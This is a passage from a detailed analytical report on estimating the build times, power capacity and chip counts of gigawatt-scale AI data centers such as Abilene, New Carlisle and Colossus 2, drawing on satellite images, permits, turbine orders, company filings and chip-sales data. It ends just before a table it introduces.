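The decimals come from the arithmetic, and none of the dates is accurate to a tenth of a month. Facility power is calculated as 1.2 times IT power for New Carlisle, because Amazon is a hyperscaler, and 1.4 times for the other two.

Epoch AI inferred the June 2025 date at New Carlisle from finished roofs, but has since found some confirmation. The head of AWS said in an interview on October 17, 2025, that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the first seven buildings. First operation therefore came at most 20 months after land clearing. Epoch AI estimated the gigawatt date, March 2026, from how long earlier buildings took from a similar stage. Cleanview's own satellite analysis gave the same date, which is some reassurance, although both groups could be wrong if they assume that finished buildings are running.

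Cleanview adds that New Carlisle had five times Abilene's capacity at that point. It appears to have divided New Carlisle's 1 GW of facility power by Abilene's 200 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power were 910 MW for New Carlisle and 206 MW for Abilene, a ratio of 4.4.

For Colossus 2, the sizes are better known than the dates. SpaceX's prospectus describes a first cluster with about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets as the power of the GPU servers alone and multiplies by 1.14 to get IT power. It chose October 19, 2025, as the completion date because the turbines and batteries looked connected in an image from that day, and posts by Musk supported the timing. Bisnow's figure of six months to 200 MW fits an earlier date, September 8, which was just over six months after land clearing. The site then had enough chillers for 200 MW, but the gas turbines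 were not fully connected. The 91 days that SpaceX reports for the first cluster must have started much later than the clearing. If they ended on October 19, they began around July 20.

The 1 GW date for Colossus 2 could be off by some weeks. The site had an estimated 490 MW of IT power on April 6, 2026, and 946 MW at the next estimate, on June 15. It presumably crossed 1 GW of facility power between those dates, which would make the build time 13 to 15.5 months. On November 27, Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site to 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100e, which put Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle in power as well as compute. The changelog lists the increase as a revision rather than new construction, so it is unclear when the extra capacity started running.

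Measuring the gigawatt in IT power would change the results considerably. New Carlisle reached a gigawatt of IT power only in October 2026, after 32 months, by Epoch AI's estimate. Colossus 2 had reached it by the November revision, after 21 months at most. Abilene has 824 MW and would need more buildings to reach a gigawatt.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a general build time of 2.1 years, or about 25 months, for gigawatt-scale data centers. New Carlisle's build time is almost exactly the same, Abilene's is about four months longer, and Colossus 2's is about ten months shorter. The two new sites, New Carlisle and Abilene, average 27 months. Colossus 2 is excluded from that average because it started with an existing building.

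The 2.1-year figure is a reasonable guide to the middle of the range, but very few completed builds can support it. The fourth-largest site, Meta's Prometheus, has 676 MW of IT power according to the Epoch AI hub, which comes to less than 1 GW of facility power even at a peak PUE of 1.4. An average over more than three sites would therefore have to include projected dates. Individual projects can also be far from the typical figure. Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years in November 2025, before the sites it tracks had reached 1 GW.

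First operation is an even less uniform milestone. Abilene and New Carlisle both reached it in about 16 months, but New Carlisle had nearly four times as much IT power at that point. Comparing only the months would make the two builds look equally fast.

### Outages, partial load and separate clusters

An operational date marks when capacity became available, but the capacity may not stay available. Power and cooling faults took Abilene offline for days at a time in the winter after Crusoe announced that the first phase was running. Trackers don't normally subtract such outages, so a site that is down for three days a month loses a tenth of its computing time but keeps its full rating in megawatts.

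A running site also doesn't use all the power it can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* defines operational capacity as the power that a facility can already draw. Sites usually draw 60–80% of capacity, so Abilene, with a capacity of 1,154 MW, would average less than a gigawatt, roughly 690 to 920 MW.

This does not necessarily conflict with Oracle's figure of 97.9% GPU utilization in the quarter to August 2026. Magouyrk gave that figure alongside others for contract renewals and resale prices, so it probably means the share of GPUs that customers were renting (Constellation Research). It also covers Oracle's whole fleet, not just Abilene.

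For training, it matters more whether the chips work as one cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings that share an owner or operator as one data center, and notes that they "may or may not be networked together". Its H100e total for a site is therefore an upper limit on what a single job there could use.

Adding up the chips at a site does not show that they work together as one cluster. At Colossus 2, for example, SpaceX's prospectus describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and then an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Some of these clusters may be able to work together, but according to Epoch AI, the site is shared by Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues made the same distinction in September 2025, when they ranked Colossus 1 as the largest "fully operational, single-coherent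 cluster". They left out Google because it trains across several data centers. By Epoch AI's estimates, New Carlisle already had 300,000 H100e running, against roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s at Colossus 1, but the ranking compared single clusters.

At Abilene, each building can run up to 50,000 GPUs on one network, according to ENR. The plan for the finished campus is to connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs in all eight buildings on a single network. Oracle (2025) announced the system for this in October 2025 and says it can connect GPUs across multiple data centers. Joining the buildings is a separate step that can come after the last building opens. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene before the campus was complete, so a large part of the site could evidently work on one model by the summer of 2026. It is not clear from Oracle's statement whether that run used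 one building or several.

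## Reading construction progress and power capacity from satellite images

Most of the build dates for Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus come from satellite images, and so do many published power figures. The images show outdoor work well, from cleared ground to the cooling units beside a finished building, but they can't show racks or chips. Analysts therefore infer opening dates and power capacities from what is visible outside, and some of these inferences are much more reliable than others.

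Researchers disagree about how far to trust satellite images. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about how many chips a site has, what kind they are or how much power they use. The federation agrees that the images don't show the chips, but defends using them to follow construction and make rough estimates of capacity.

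### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from an announcement, a news article or another database, and then looks for the exact location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched Amazon's in Indiana, which confirmed that the site was Amazon's. The researchers also find some sites by accident. They came across sites belonging to AWS and Microsoft while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio.

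Finding a data center in satellite images is harder without a lead on its location. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even a very large data center may look too generic to identify, and that smaller ones can be inside ordinary commercial buildings. Epoch AI also expects to miss many sites under 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. Image-based databases are therefore more useful for tracking giant campuses than for estimating a country's total compute.

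Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units look like boxes with fans on top, along the walls or on the roof. They must be outdoors to release heat into the atmosphere. Backup generators are plainer boxes in neat rows. A substation in the United States usually looks like a gray slab with transformers and cables on it, but in China a building often covers it. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

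The type of cooling matters for estimating power. An evaporative cooling tower lets some of the hot water evaporate and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller blows air over refrigerant coils and has many small fans, 24 per unit at Abilene. Colossus 1 uses both types of cooling.

### What each kind of image can date

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels 10 meters wide. These images show land clearing, roads and roofs, but a cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across is only about half a pixel wide. At 30 centimeters per pixel, the same fan is 18 pixels wide, so an analyst can count the fans on each unit.

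The Federation of American Scientists compared a free satellite image of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates with a sharper one from a month later. The free image, taken by Sentinel-2 on October 14, 2024, one day before the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground, shows the outline of the site with a dark line inside it. That was enough to date the work, but only the sharper image showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

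A recent sharp image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so analysts have few. Epoch AI has five for New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, a log of a Google site in Iowa, lists two, plus views from Google Earth.

With so few images, equipment installation is much harder to date than a roof. By the end of August 2024, the first building at Council Bluffs had all its generators and cooling towers, but construction was continuing and almost no cars were parked there. By February 2025, construction had ended and many cars were parked there. Epoch AI chose a date in the middle, November 19, 2024, which could be wrong by about three months in either direction. It then assumed that the second building would also need three months from finished equipment to operation. Since those three months were a guess, any error in the first date carries over to the second.

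| Image source | What it can show | What it can date |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, 10 m per pixel, free | Land clearing, roads, foundations, roofs | The change itself, to within days, or weeks if it is cloudy |
| Commercial satellites, 30–50 cm per pixel, paid | Cooling units, generators, substations, parked cars | A change between two images, often months apart |
| Ordinary drone images | Spinning fans, exact types of equipment | Operation on the day of the flight |
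| Thermal drone images | Warm and cold cooling units | Heat output on the day of the flight |

### Signs that a building is running

Some images show equipment in use. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion*, which covers a site in Nebraska, treats two buildings as operational because vapor was rising from their cooling towers. At Council Bluffs, Epoch AI took vapor from five of the seven towers on each of two buildings as a sign that both were running close to full capacity. Vapor shows that a tower is working, but it is weak evidence of how heavily the tower is being used.

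Water vapor condenses more easily in cold air, and the images with visible vapor at Papillion and Council Bluffs all date from January or February. A summer image without vapor would therefore be weak evidence that a building was not running.

Moving fans are a sign of operation that depends less on the weather. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports colored "ghosts" on some of the cooling-tower fans at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They probably appear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment as the blades turn. Drone images can show the movement more directly, and Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* uses them to confirm that a building was operational.

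Parked cars are weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts them among the signs that one building had opened, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that vehicles only suggest staff are on site.

Thermal cameras can show whether a building is giving off heat. SynMax flew a thermal drone over Abilene and found that all the heat exchangers at the first two buildings were warm. Its *Vulcan Weekly Research* calls this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" and treats cold exchangers as a sign that a building is idle. The article seems to date from early December 2025, so the second building was evidently active to some degree a few weeks before the date Epoch AI gives for it being fully operational.

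But "definitive" is too strong, and SynMax is advertising its own service. The company expects the next two buildings to give off heat intermittently during testing, before handover. Warm exchangers therefore rule out an empty building but can't show how many chips are installed or whether they are doing useful work.

Satellites may eventually make such checks routine. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be sharp enough to show heat from roofs, chillers and substations.

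### The 150-day rule

Often there is no direct sign that a building is operating. Epoch AI then assumes by default that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* assigns no capacity to a building with a finished roof, because its cooling towers and generators have only foundations.

At New Carlisle, Epoch AI used the rule for some dates but had to depart from it for others. It applied the rule directly to the first seven buildings, which gave an opening date of June 23, 2025.

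Building 11 had its roof by May 10, 2025, so under the rule it would be running by October 7. But crews were still installing generators in late September. Epoch AI did not count the building as running until December 23, when the generators and roof chimneys of buildings 8–11 looked complete.

Building 16 had its roof by September 26, which suggests a date of February 23, 2026. An image from February 9 still showed a few unfinished generators at buildings 12–16, so Epoch AI chose the later date of March 23.

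The date for buildings 17 and 18 is the least certain. Their roofs were almost complete on December 23, 2025. Epoch AI allowed one month to finish them, then the usual five, then four more because the equipment outside was late. Counting 30 days to a month gives:

Dec 23, 2025 + 30 + 150 + 120 days = Oct 19, 2026

That is exactly the date in the log, and also when New Carlisle passes a gigawatt of IT power, so that milestone depends on one image and three assumptions. The newest high-resolution image of the site is from June 3, when the generators and cooling around the two buildings were still under construction.

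A few outside sources help check these dates. If the first seven buildings were running by about April 2025, as DataCenterNews implies, they needed only about three months after the last roof went on, so the rule's estimate was too late. Its estimates for the later buildings were too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the campus to reach 1 GW of facility power in January 2026, but its log now lists March. A press release from Aterio, another data center tracker, also reports a fourth-quarter delay at Project Rainier, the Amazon program that includes New Carlisle (*U.S. AI Data Center Development Reaccelerates in January as Multi-Gigawatt Projects Advance*).

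Compared with other sites, 150 days seems short. The table adds buildings from Council Bluffs and from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Most of the operation dates are estimates.

| Building | Roof complete | Operational | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha 1 | About Oct 2023 | Apr 8, 2024 | 6 months |
| Omaha 2 | About Mar 2024 | Nov 19, 2024 | 8 months |
| New Carlisle 11 | By May 10, 2025 | Dec 23, 2025 | At least 7 months |
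| New Carlisle 16 | By Sep 26, 2025 | Mar 23, 2026 | At least 6 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta 4 | Between Oct 2025 and Feb 2026 | June 14, 2026 | 4–8 months |
| Council Bluffs 3 | By Nov 19, 2024 | Between Jan and July 2026 | At least 14 months |

Council Bluffs shows why the exception for missing equipment is necessary. Without it, the rule would have counted the third building as running in April 2025, but the building still had only four of its seven cooling towers in January 2026.

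A building may not be ready to operate even when all its equipment is in place. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a useful test because the company gave the opening date. The cooling units and generators at the first building looked complete on September 26, 2025, although there was still construction around it. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the start of operation on April 16, 2026, which was 202 days after the equipment looked complete and even longer after the roof was finished.

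These are too few buildings to give a better estimate than 150 days, but the rule seems more reliable as a minimum than as an average. A date based on it alone is more likely to be too early than too late.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment gives some idea of how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its visible features: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. (The approach has an academic parallel in Barth, Menberg and colleagues, in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*.) A formula then converts cooling into IT power:

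IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Multiplying the resulting IT power by the peak PUE gives total facility power. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that cooling equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting. Cooling capacity should therefore lie between IT power and total facility power, so the overhead is more than 1 but less than the peak PUE.

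A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first step. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document gives the capacity of the towers as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 BTU per hour or 4,396 watts of heat:

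144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The model's figure is within 1% of the permit's, but both are nominal. The convention amounts to assuming that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower, whereas the actual drop varies with the weather and the load.

The match also does not test the second step, the conversion from cooling to IT power. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI uses for Google, 210.5 MW of cooling should correspond to between 175 and 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI credits each Omaha building with 79 MW. It uses the same figure for each of the three operational buildings at Council Bluffs and at Papillion, so the figure must be based on something other than the tower count.

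The backup generators suggest that the lower figure is closer. The third building at Council Bluffs, which also has seven towers, has 34 generators. If they are meant to carry the whole building, as is common, each would have to supply about 2.8 MW to support 79 MW of IT power, but about 6 MW to support the load that the towers imply. For comparison, Aterio reports that the generators in an air permit for an Amazon campus near Reno, Nevada, are rated at 3.5 MW each.

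Google presumably installs much more cooling than the chips in these buildings need. If so, an estimate of IT power based on its cooling towers will be too high, even though the estimate of cooling capacity is accurate.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model was nearly exact in both. At other sites it compares the model with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips:

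IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but rarely has a chip count. The cooling model's estimates range from 77% to 118% of such reference figures. For a reference of 500 MW, the model's estimate would fall between 385 and 590 MW.

This range probably understates the model's error. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data used to test it. Fitting those sites is easier than predicting a new one. Some of the reference values are also estimates.

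For a new site, a wider margin is safer. Epoch AI's additional analysis found that about 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 500 MW means about an 80% chance that the true value is between about 360 and 700 MW. Based on product specifications, errors can reach a factor of two, because a cooling unit's capacity depends on how the operator runs it, including the fan speed. When Epoch AI launched its data center hub, it wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins", which fits the two best cases better than it fits a factor of 1.4.

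Other evidence can narrow the range, but estimates still differ substantially even at Abilene, one of the best-documented sites. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building there, from company reports and its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. For the full campus of eight buildings, the lowest estimate gives 1.1 GW and the highest 1.5 GW.

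Estimates for Colossus 1 based on its cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The published expected capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

The substations were more informative there. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published a capacity of 150 MW for one of them. A newer substation on the site was about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility did plan to supply that amount through it. Comparing substation sizes won't always give a data center's capacity, because a nearby substation may serve other customers too.

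### Where the cooling model fails

The model's most obvious failure was at Fairwater Wisconsin. Its cooling system has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. From above, these are easy to mistake for the fans of evaporative cooling towers, which are nearly as large at Omaha. Epoch AI made that mistake and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove heat less efficiently because they don't evaporate water.

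Epoch AI now estimates that the first building has 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original result, and bases its estimates for the site on company disclosures, filings and chip data instead of the cooling model. It caught the error because the original result was absurdly high. If the wrong cooling type had only doubled the estimate, the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

Standard AWS buildings have no obvious cooling fans to count, though Epoch AI notes that one building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The New Carlisle campus, one of the few sites that have reached a gigawatt, uses outside air for cooling, so the model doesn't apply there. Epoch AI relies instead on chip data, filings and outside reporting. Images still help to date the buildings, but on their own they give little idea of how much power the campus uses. Epoch AI expects outside-air cooling to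 become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

Outside the United States, there is often less evidence to check the images against. One example is the Horinger campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment to decide which buildings were likely to hold AI chips. They excluded the North zone, where one building had three cooling towers and another had no visible cooling. That left four buildings with dense cooling, for which the model estimated 286 MW of IT power.

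Epoch AI lists only 216 MW for the same four buildings. Most or all of the difference is because Epoch AI multiplies capacity by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. That percentage is for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, so Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier. Epoch AI estimates that three of the four buildings, with 170 MW, are operational.

The dates at Horinger depend heavily on a few images. One building was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers. In March 2026 it had the extra towers, but a crane was still over it and no vapor was visible. Epoch AI concluded from moving fans and parked cars that the building was operational on May 12, 2026, almost 15 months after the structure was largely finished. For the fourth building, Epoch AI started from a local government notice of completion in September 2026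 and added three months for installing servers, which gives December 22.

The chip estimate is more uncertain than the power estimate. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

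Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the IT power of another large site in Inner Mongolia at 221 MW, based on satellite images, the cooling model and chip data, without the regulatory filings or company disclosures that support many other estimates. It names ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The largest data center tenant in China files no annual report with US regulators, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese.

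## What permits, equipment orders, company filings and chip sales add

In the United States, analysts can usually check satellite images against permit applications, turbine makers' announcements of large orders, and listed companies' reports to shareholders. They can also compare the sites they have found with a worldwide total from chip sales. But permits and orders show only what builders plan to do, and sales show that chips were delivered, not that they are running.

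### Permits and building filings

A data center's air permit typically lists its backup generators and the capacity of each. Operators often size these generators to carry the whole site at peak load, so their total capacity gives a first estimate of facility power. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that training runs tolerate interruptions better than services with live users. A permit for 100 generators of 3 MW each could belong to a 300 MW site or a much larger one.

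The permit application for a site with its own gas turbines may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the owner, which images can't supply. Other legal documents sometimes help, such as a tax abatement agreement for Crusoe's Goodnight data center.

Permits can become outdated when plans change. At Abilene, Crusoe's permits covered 360 MW of gas turbines, which was a reasonable guide to the first phase because its two buildings need about 290 MW of facility power. But Crusoe later expanded its plan to eight buildings and 1.2 GW, more than three times the permitted capacity. In Wisconsin, construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus paused in January 2025, and a permit issued before then would not have reflected the delay.

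Building filings are more useful for dates. In Milam County, Texas, where SB Energy is building another Stargate site, filings indicated that the first building would be delivered by October 2026, according to Epoch AI. A satellite image from March 2026 showed steel framing and roofing, so the date was plausible. But the date applies to the building and not to its chips, and Epoch AI does not expect the whole campus to be complete until late 2028. A precise date in a filing may also be little more than a default, as the identical one-year schedules at Abilene suggest.

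Only some local governments put their permits online, so not finding one is weak evidence that a project doesn't exist.

### Turbine orders

An equipment order shows that a company has committed money to a power supply, and it may become public before the equipment is visible on the ground. GE Vernova (2025) announced in July 2025 that Crusoe had ordered 29 of its LM2500XPRESS gas turbines, 10 in December 2024 and 19 in June 2025. The 29 turbines would provide nearly 1 GW in total, or about 34 MW each.

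The order did not specify where the turbines would go. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, a profile of the site, suggests that most or all of them could be for Abilene, because the numbers fit:

1,000 MW (GE Vernova) + 180 MW (Solar Titan turbines) = 1,180 MW

This is very close to the planned 1.2 GW. But Cleanview found only five of the GE Vernova turbines there. Those five and the Titans make up the permitted 360 MW. The other 24, about 830 MW in total, had no confirmed location. The on-site plant looked complete in March 2026, and Abilene's two substations can supply about 1.2 GW from the grid. So the order may match the size of the campus only by coincidence, especially since Crusoe has other data centers to power.

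Orders are also a poor guide to timing unless the delivery date is known. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that Crusoe's Abilene gas plant took 13 months to build, from December 2024, when the first order was placed, to January 2026. Other buyers may wait much longer. Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* reports deliveries stretching into 2029. GE Vernova plans to raise production to 24 GW a year by 2028, but even at that rate the backlog would take more than three years to build.

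Adding up orders can also count the same power twice. Boom Supersonic's *Baker Hughes Secures 1.21 Gigawatt Generator Order* (2026) describes an order for 25 electric generators, which follows an earlier order for six. Boom will pair these with its own 42 MW gas turbines. The generators and the turbines are parts of the same power units, so a tracker that added Baker Hughes's sales to Boom's would double the real capacity. (At 42 MW each, 31 units would provide 1.3 GW, slightly more than the announced total, so a couple may be spares.)

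### Company filings and their units

Companies can face legal liability for false statements in securities filings and on earnings calls, so claims made there are more reliable than an unsupported post by an executive. But a true statement can still be too vague to use for measurement. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, for example, Nvidia mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed "a meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue through cloud purchases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, but Epoch AI could not tell whether "meaningful" meant more than 10%, a common threshold for such disclosures.

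SpaceX's prospectus has a similar problem with units. It defines "compute" as infrastructure, including processors, networking, storage and power systems. It defines "gigawatt-scale" as designed to "generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more, so the term would cover a large enough power plant with no chips. The glossary doesn't define "compute power", the phrase SpaceX uses for the capacity of its clusters.

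The number of chips gives some idea of what the phrase means. Epoch AI puts server power at 1,275 W per H100 or H200, 1,833 W per GB200 and 1,944 W per GB300. The table uses these figures to calculate the power of the first cluster at Colossus 2, which has 110,000 GB200s, and of that cluster combined with the second cluster and all of Colossus 1. It multiplies server power by 1.14 to get IT power, and assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for facility power.

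| | First cluster at Colossus 2 | Colossus 1 and first two clusters at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers alone | 202 MW | 726 MW |
| IT power | 230 MW | 827 MW |
| Facility power | 322 MW | 1,158 MW |
| SpaceX's "compute power" | About 210 MW | About 1,000 MW |

For the first cluster, SpaceX's figure is closest to the power of the servers alone, which supports Epoch AI's reading. The total of 1,000 MW for the two sites doesn't fit that reading unless more chips were already installed. About 140,000 additional GB300s would account for the difference, and SpaceX was planning a larger expansion than that. If those chips weren't yet installed, the filing uses the same phrase for different quantities in different places.

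The market data in a company filing may also not be independent of analysts' reports. SpaceX took some of the industry figures in its prospectus from outside reports, including two by SemiAnalysis, so an analyst who cites the prospectus for one of these figures may be repeating another analyst's work.

Vague company filings can still put an upper limit on how much capacity is running. In 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a $14.2 billion deal, worth about $2.3 billion a year, to supply Meta with computing capacity. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had about $2 billion in revenue. Two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of this, and no other customer for more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta was paying at most $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year, which means at most about a third of the deal's capacity was running.

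Earnings calls can reveal which kind of power a capacity figure measures if the speaker gives enough numbers. Oracle's Clay Magouyrk said that six Abilene buildings had 618 MW, or 75% of the campus's total capacity (Epoch AI). That implies a total of 824 MW, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of IT power and is well below the 1.2 GW that Crusoe had announced. Magouyrk therefore meant IT power, although he didn't specify it.

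### The power of one Abilene building

Abilene shows how these sources work together. Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

The table makes a similar comparison using public figures rather than Epoch AI's six estimates. It shows how different kinds of evidence lead to different answers.

| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
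|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's total for the campus | 1,200 MW / 8 | 150 MW |
| Oracle's total for six buildings | 618 MW / 6 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Oracle's April 2026 post | 200 MW / 2 × 1.4 | 140 MW |
| Crusoe's chip count | 50,000 × 1,833 W × 1.14 × 1.4 | 146 MW |
| Substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) / 8 | 150 MW |
| Gas plant, if built for two buildings | 360 MW / 2 | 180 MW |

Five of the six estimates fall between 140 and 150 MW. The exception, which is based on the gas plant, is also the weakest evidence because a developer doesn't have to match its turbines to particular buildings.

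The agreement among the other five calculations is weaker evidence than it appears because they share sources and assumptions. Crusoe supplied both the campus total and the chip count. It had also reported 103 MW of IT power per building before Oracle reported a total of 618 MW, exactly six times as much, so the two companies may have used the same design figure. Three of the calculations also assume a peak PUE of 1.4. With a PUE of 1.2, Oracle's total would imply only 124 MW of facility power per building.

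Crusoe's figures provide a rough check on that assumption. Dividing 150 MW of facility power by 103 MW of IT power gives 1.46, though the campus total is rounded. The evidence therefore supports a value close to Epoch AI's 147 MW. Averaging Epoch AI's highest and lowest estimates would have given 165 MW and put too much weight on the outlier.

### Estimating chip sales

Chip sales offer a check that does not require finding any buildings. Most chip companies don't publish the number of AI chips they sell, so analysts have to estimate it from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses roughly this calculation:

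chips sold = revenue from AI computing hardware × share of revenue from one chip type / average price per chip

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and separates computing from networking. In the year to January 2025, it earned $102.3 billion from data center computing, of which Epoch AI assumes 95–99% came from hardware. Executives' comments on earnings calls give a rough split between chip generations. Chip prices, the weakest part of the calculation, come mostly from news reports and analysts.

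Buyers often pay for more than the chip. A rack with 72 GB200s costs about $3.2–3.5 million according to SemiAnalysis, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. Some of that pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia counts separately, and other companies assemble some of the racks. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Nvidia's computing revenue per GB200 is $33,000–42,000.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang provided a rare check in late 2025. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, for $100 billion outside China. This implies an average price of $25,000. Epoch AI's own breakdown of Nvidia's revenue gives about $126 billion for the same chips, which leads to quite different counts depending on the price:

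$126 billion / $25,000 ≈ 5.0 million chips

$126 billion / $30,000 = 4.2 million chips

Epoch AI raised its price assumptions partly because of Huang's statement, so the agreement between his figure and its model's current estimate of 4.3 million is not a fully independent test. For the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, the model gives 2.54 million, about 15% below the 3 million implied by Huang's figures. Epoch AI later found that a bug had inflated its prices for 2024 and 2025, which made its chip count too low.

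Even Huang's statement needed converting. He actually gave 6 million Blackwell GPUs, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.

Google's TPUs require an extra step, since Google doesn't sell them the way Nvidia sells GPUs. It buys them from Broadcom, which helps design the chips and oversees their production. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, then estimates the price from the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin:

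price = production cost / (1 − profit margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500. Epoch AI's median price for the TPU v7 is $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

Packaging data can help because it counts chips more directly. Most leading AI chips go through CoWoS, a process in which the manufacturer TSMC joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI uses TSMC's packaging revenue and capacity to estimate part of the cost of a TPU. For Amazon's Trainium2, analysts have used CoWoS allocations to estimate production itself. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million of these chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times as high as in 2024. Combining the two gives:

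1.1 million + 1.1 million / 4 ≈ 1.4 million chips

Amazon reported in February 2026 that it had "1.4 million chips landed", which matches the estimate based on packaging. The match is encouraging, but packaging happens before delivery and the Morgan Stanley figure was only a forecast. Epoch AI had first estimated 2.5 million chips, about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, partly by scaling up from the two large Trainium sites it tracked. In this case, estimating from buildings was much less accurate than estimating from packaging.

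Estimates for Huawei differ even more. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips and the research firm Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

Epoch AI bases its estimates for Nvidia, Google and Amazon on revenue, prices, company statements and packaging data rather than customs records, which might seem an obvious way to narrow these ranges.

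### From megawatts to chips at one site

Sales data also help identify the chips inside a building. If nobody has disclosed the type, Epoch AI looks at what the owner was buying and assumes that chips start running one quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of TPU v6e and v7 for a Google site that was running in the first quarter of 2026.

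It can then estimate the number of chips from the power:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one chip alone. Server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking in the same server, and IT overhead is again 1.14.

Abilene's first building had 103 MW of IT power and used GB200s. Epoch AI's factors imply about 1,200 W for the chip itself and a server overhead of about 1.53, which gives 1,833 W per chip:

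103,000,000 W / (1,833 W × 1.14) ≈ 49,300 chips

Crusoe gave a figure of 50,000 chips per building, so the formula's estimate is within 2%. This case is easy because the chip type was known. The next table shows how the estimate would change if an analyst assumed a different chip in the same 103 MW.

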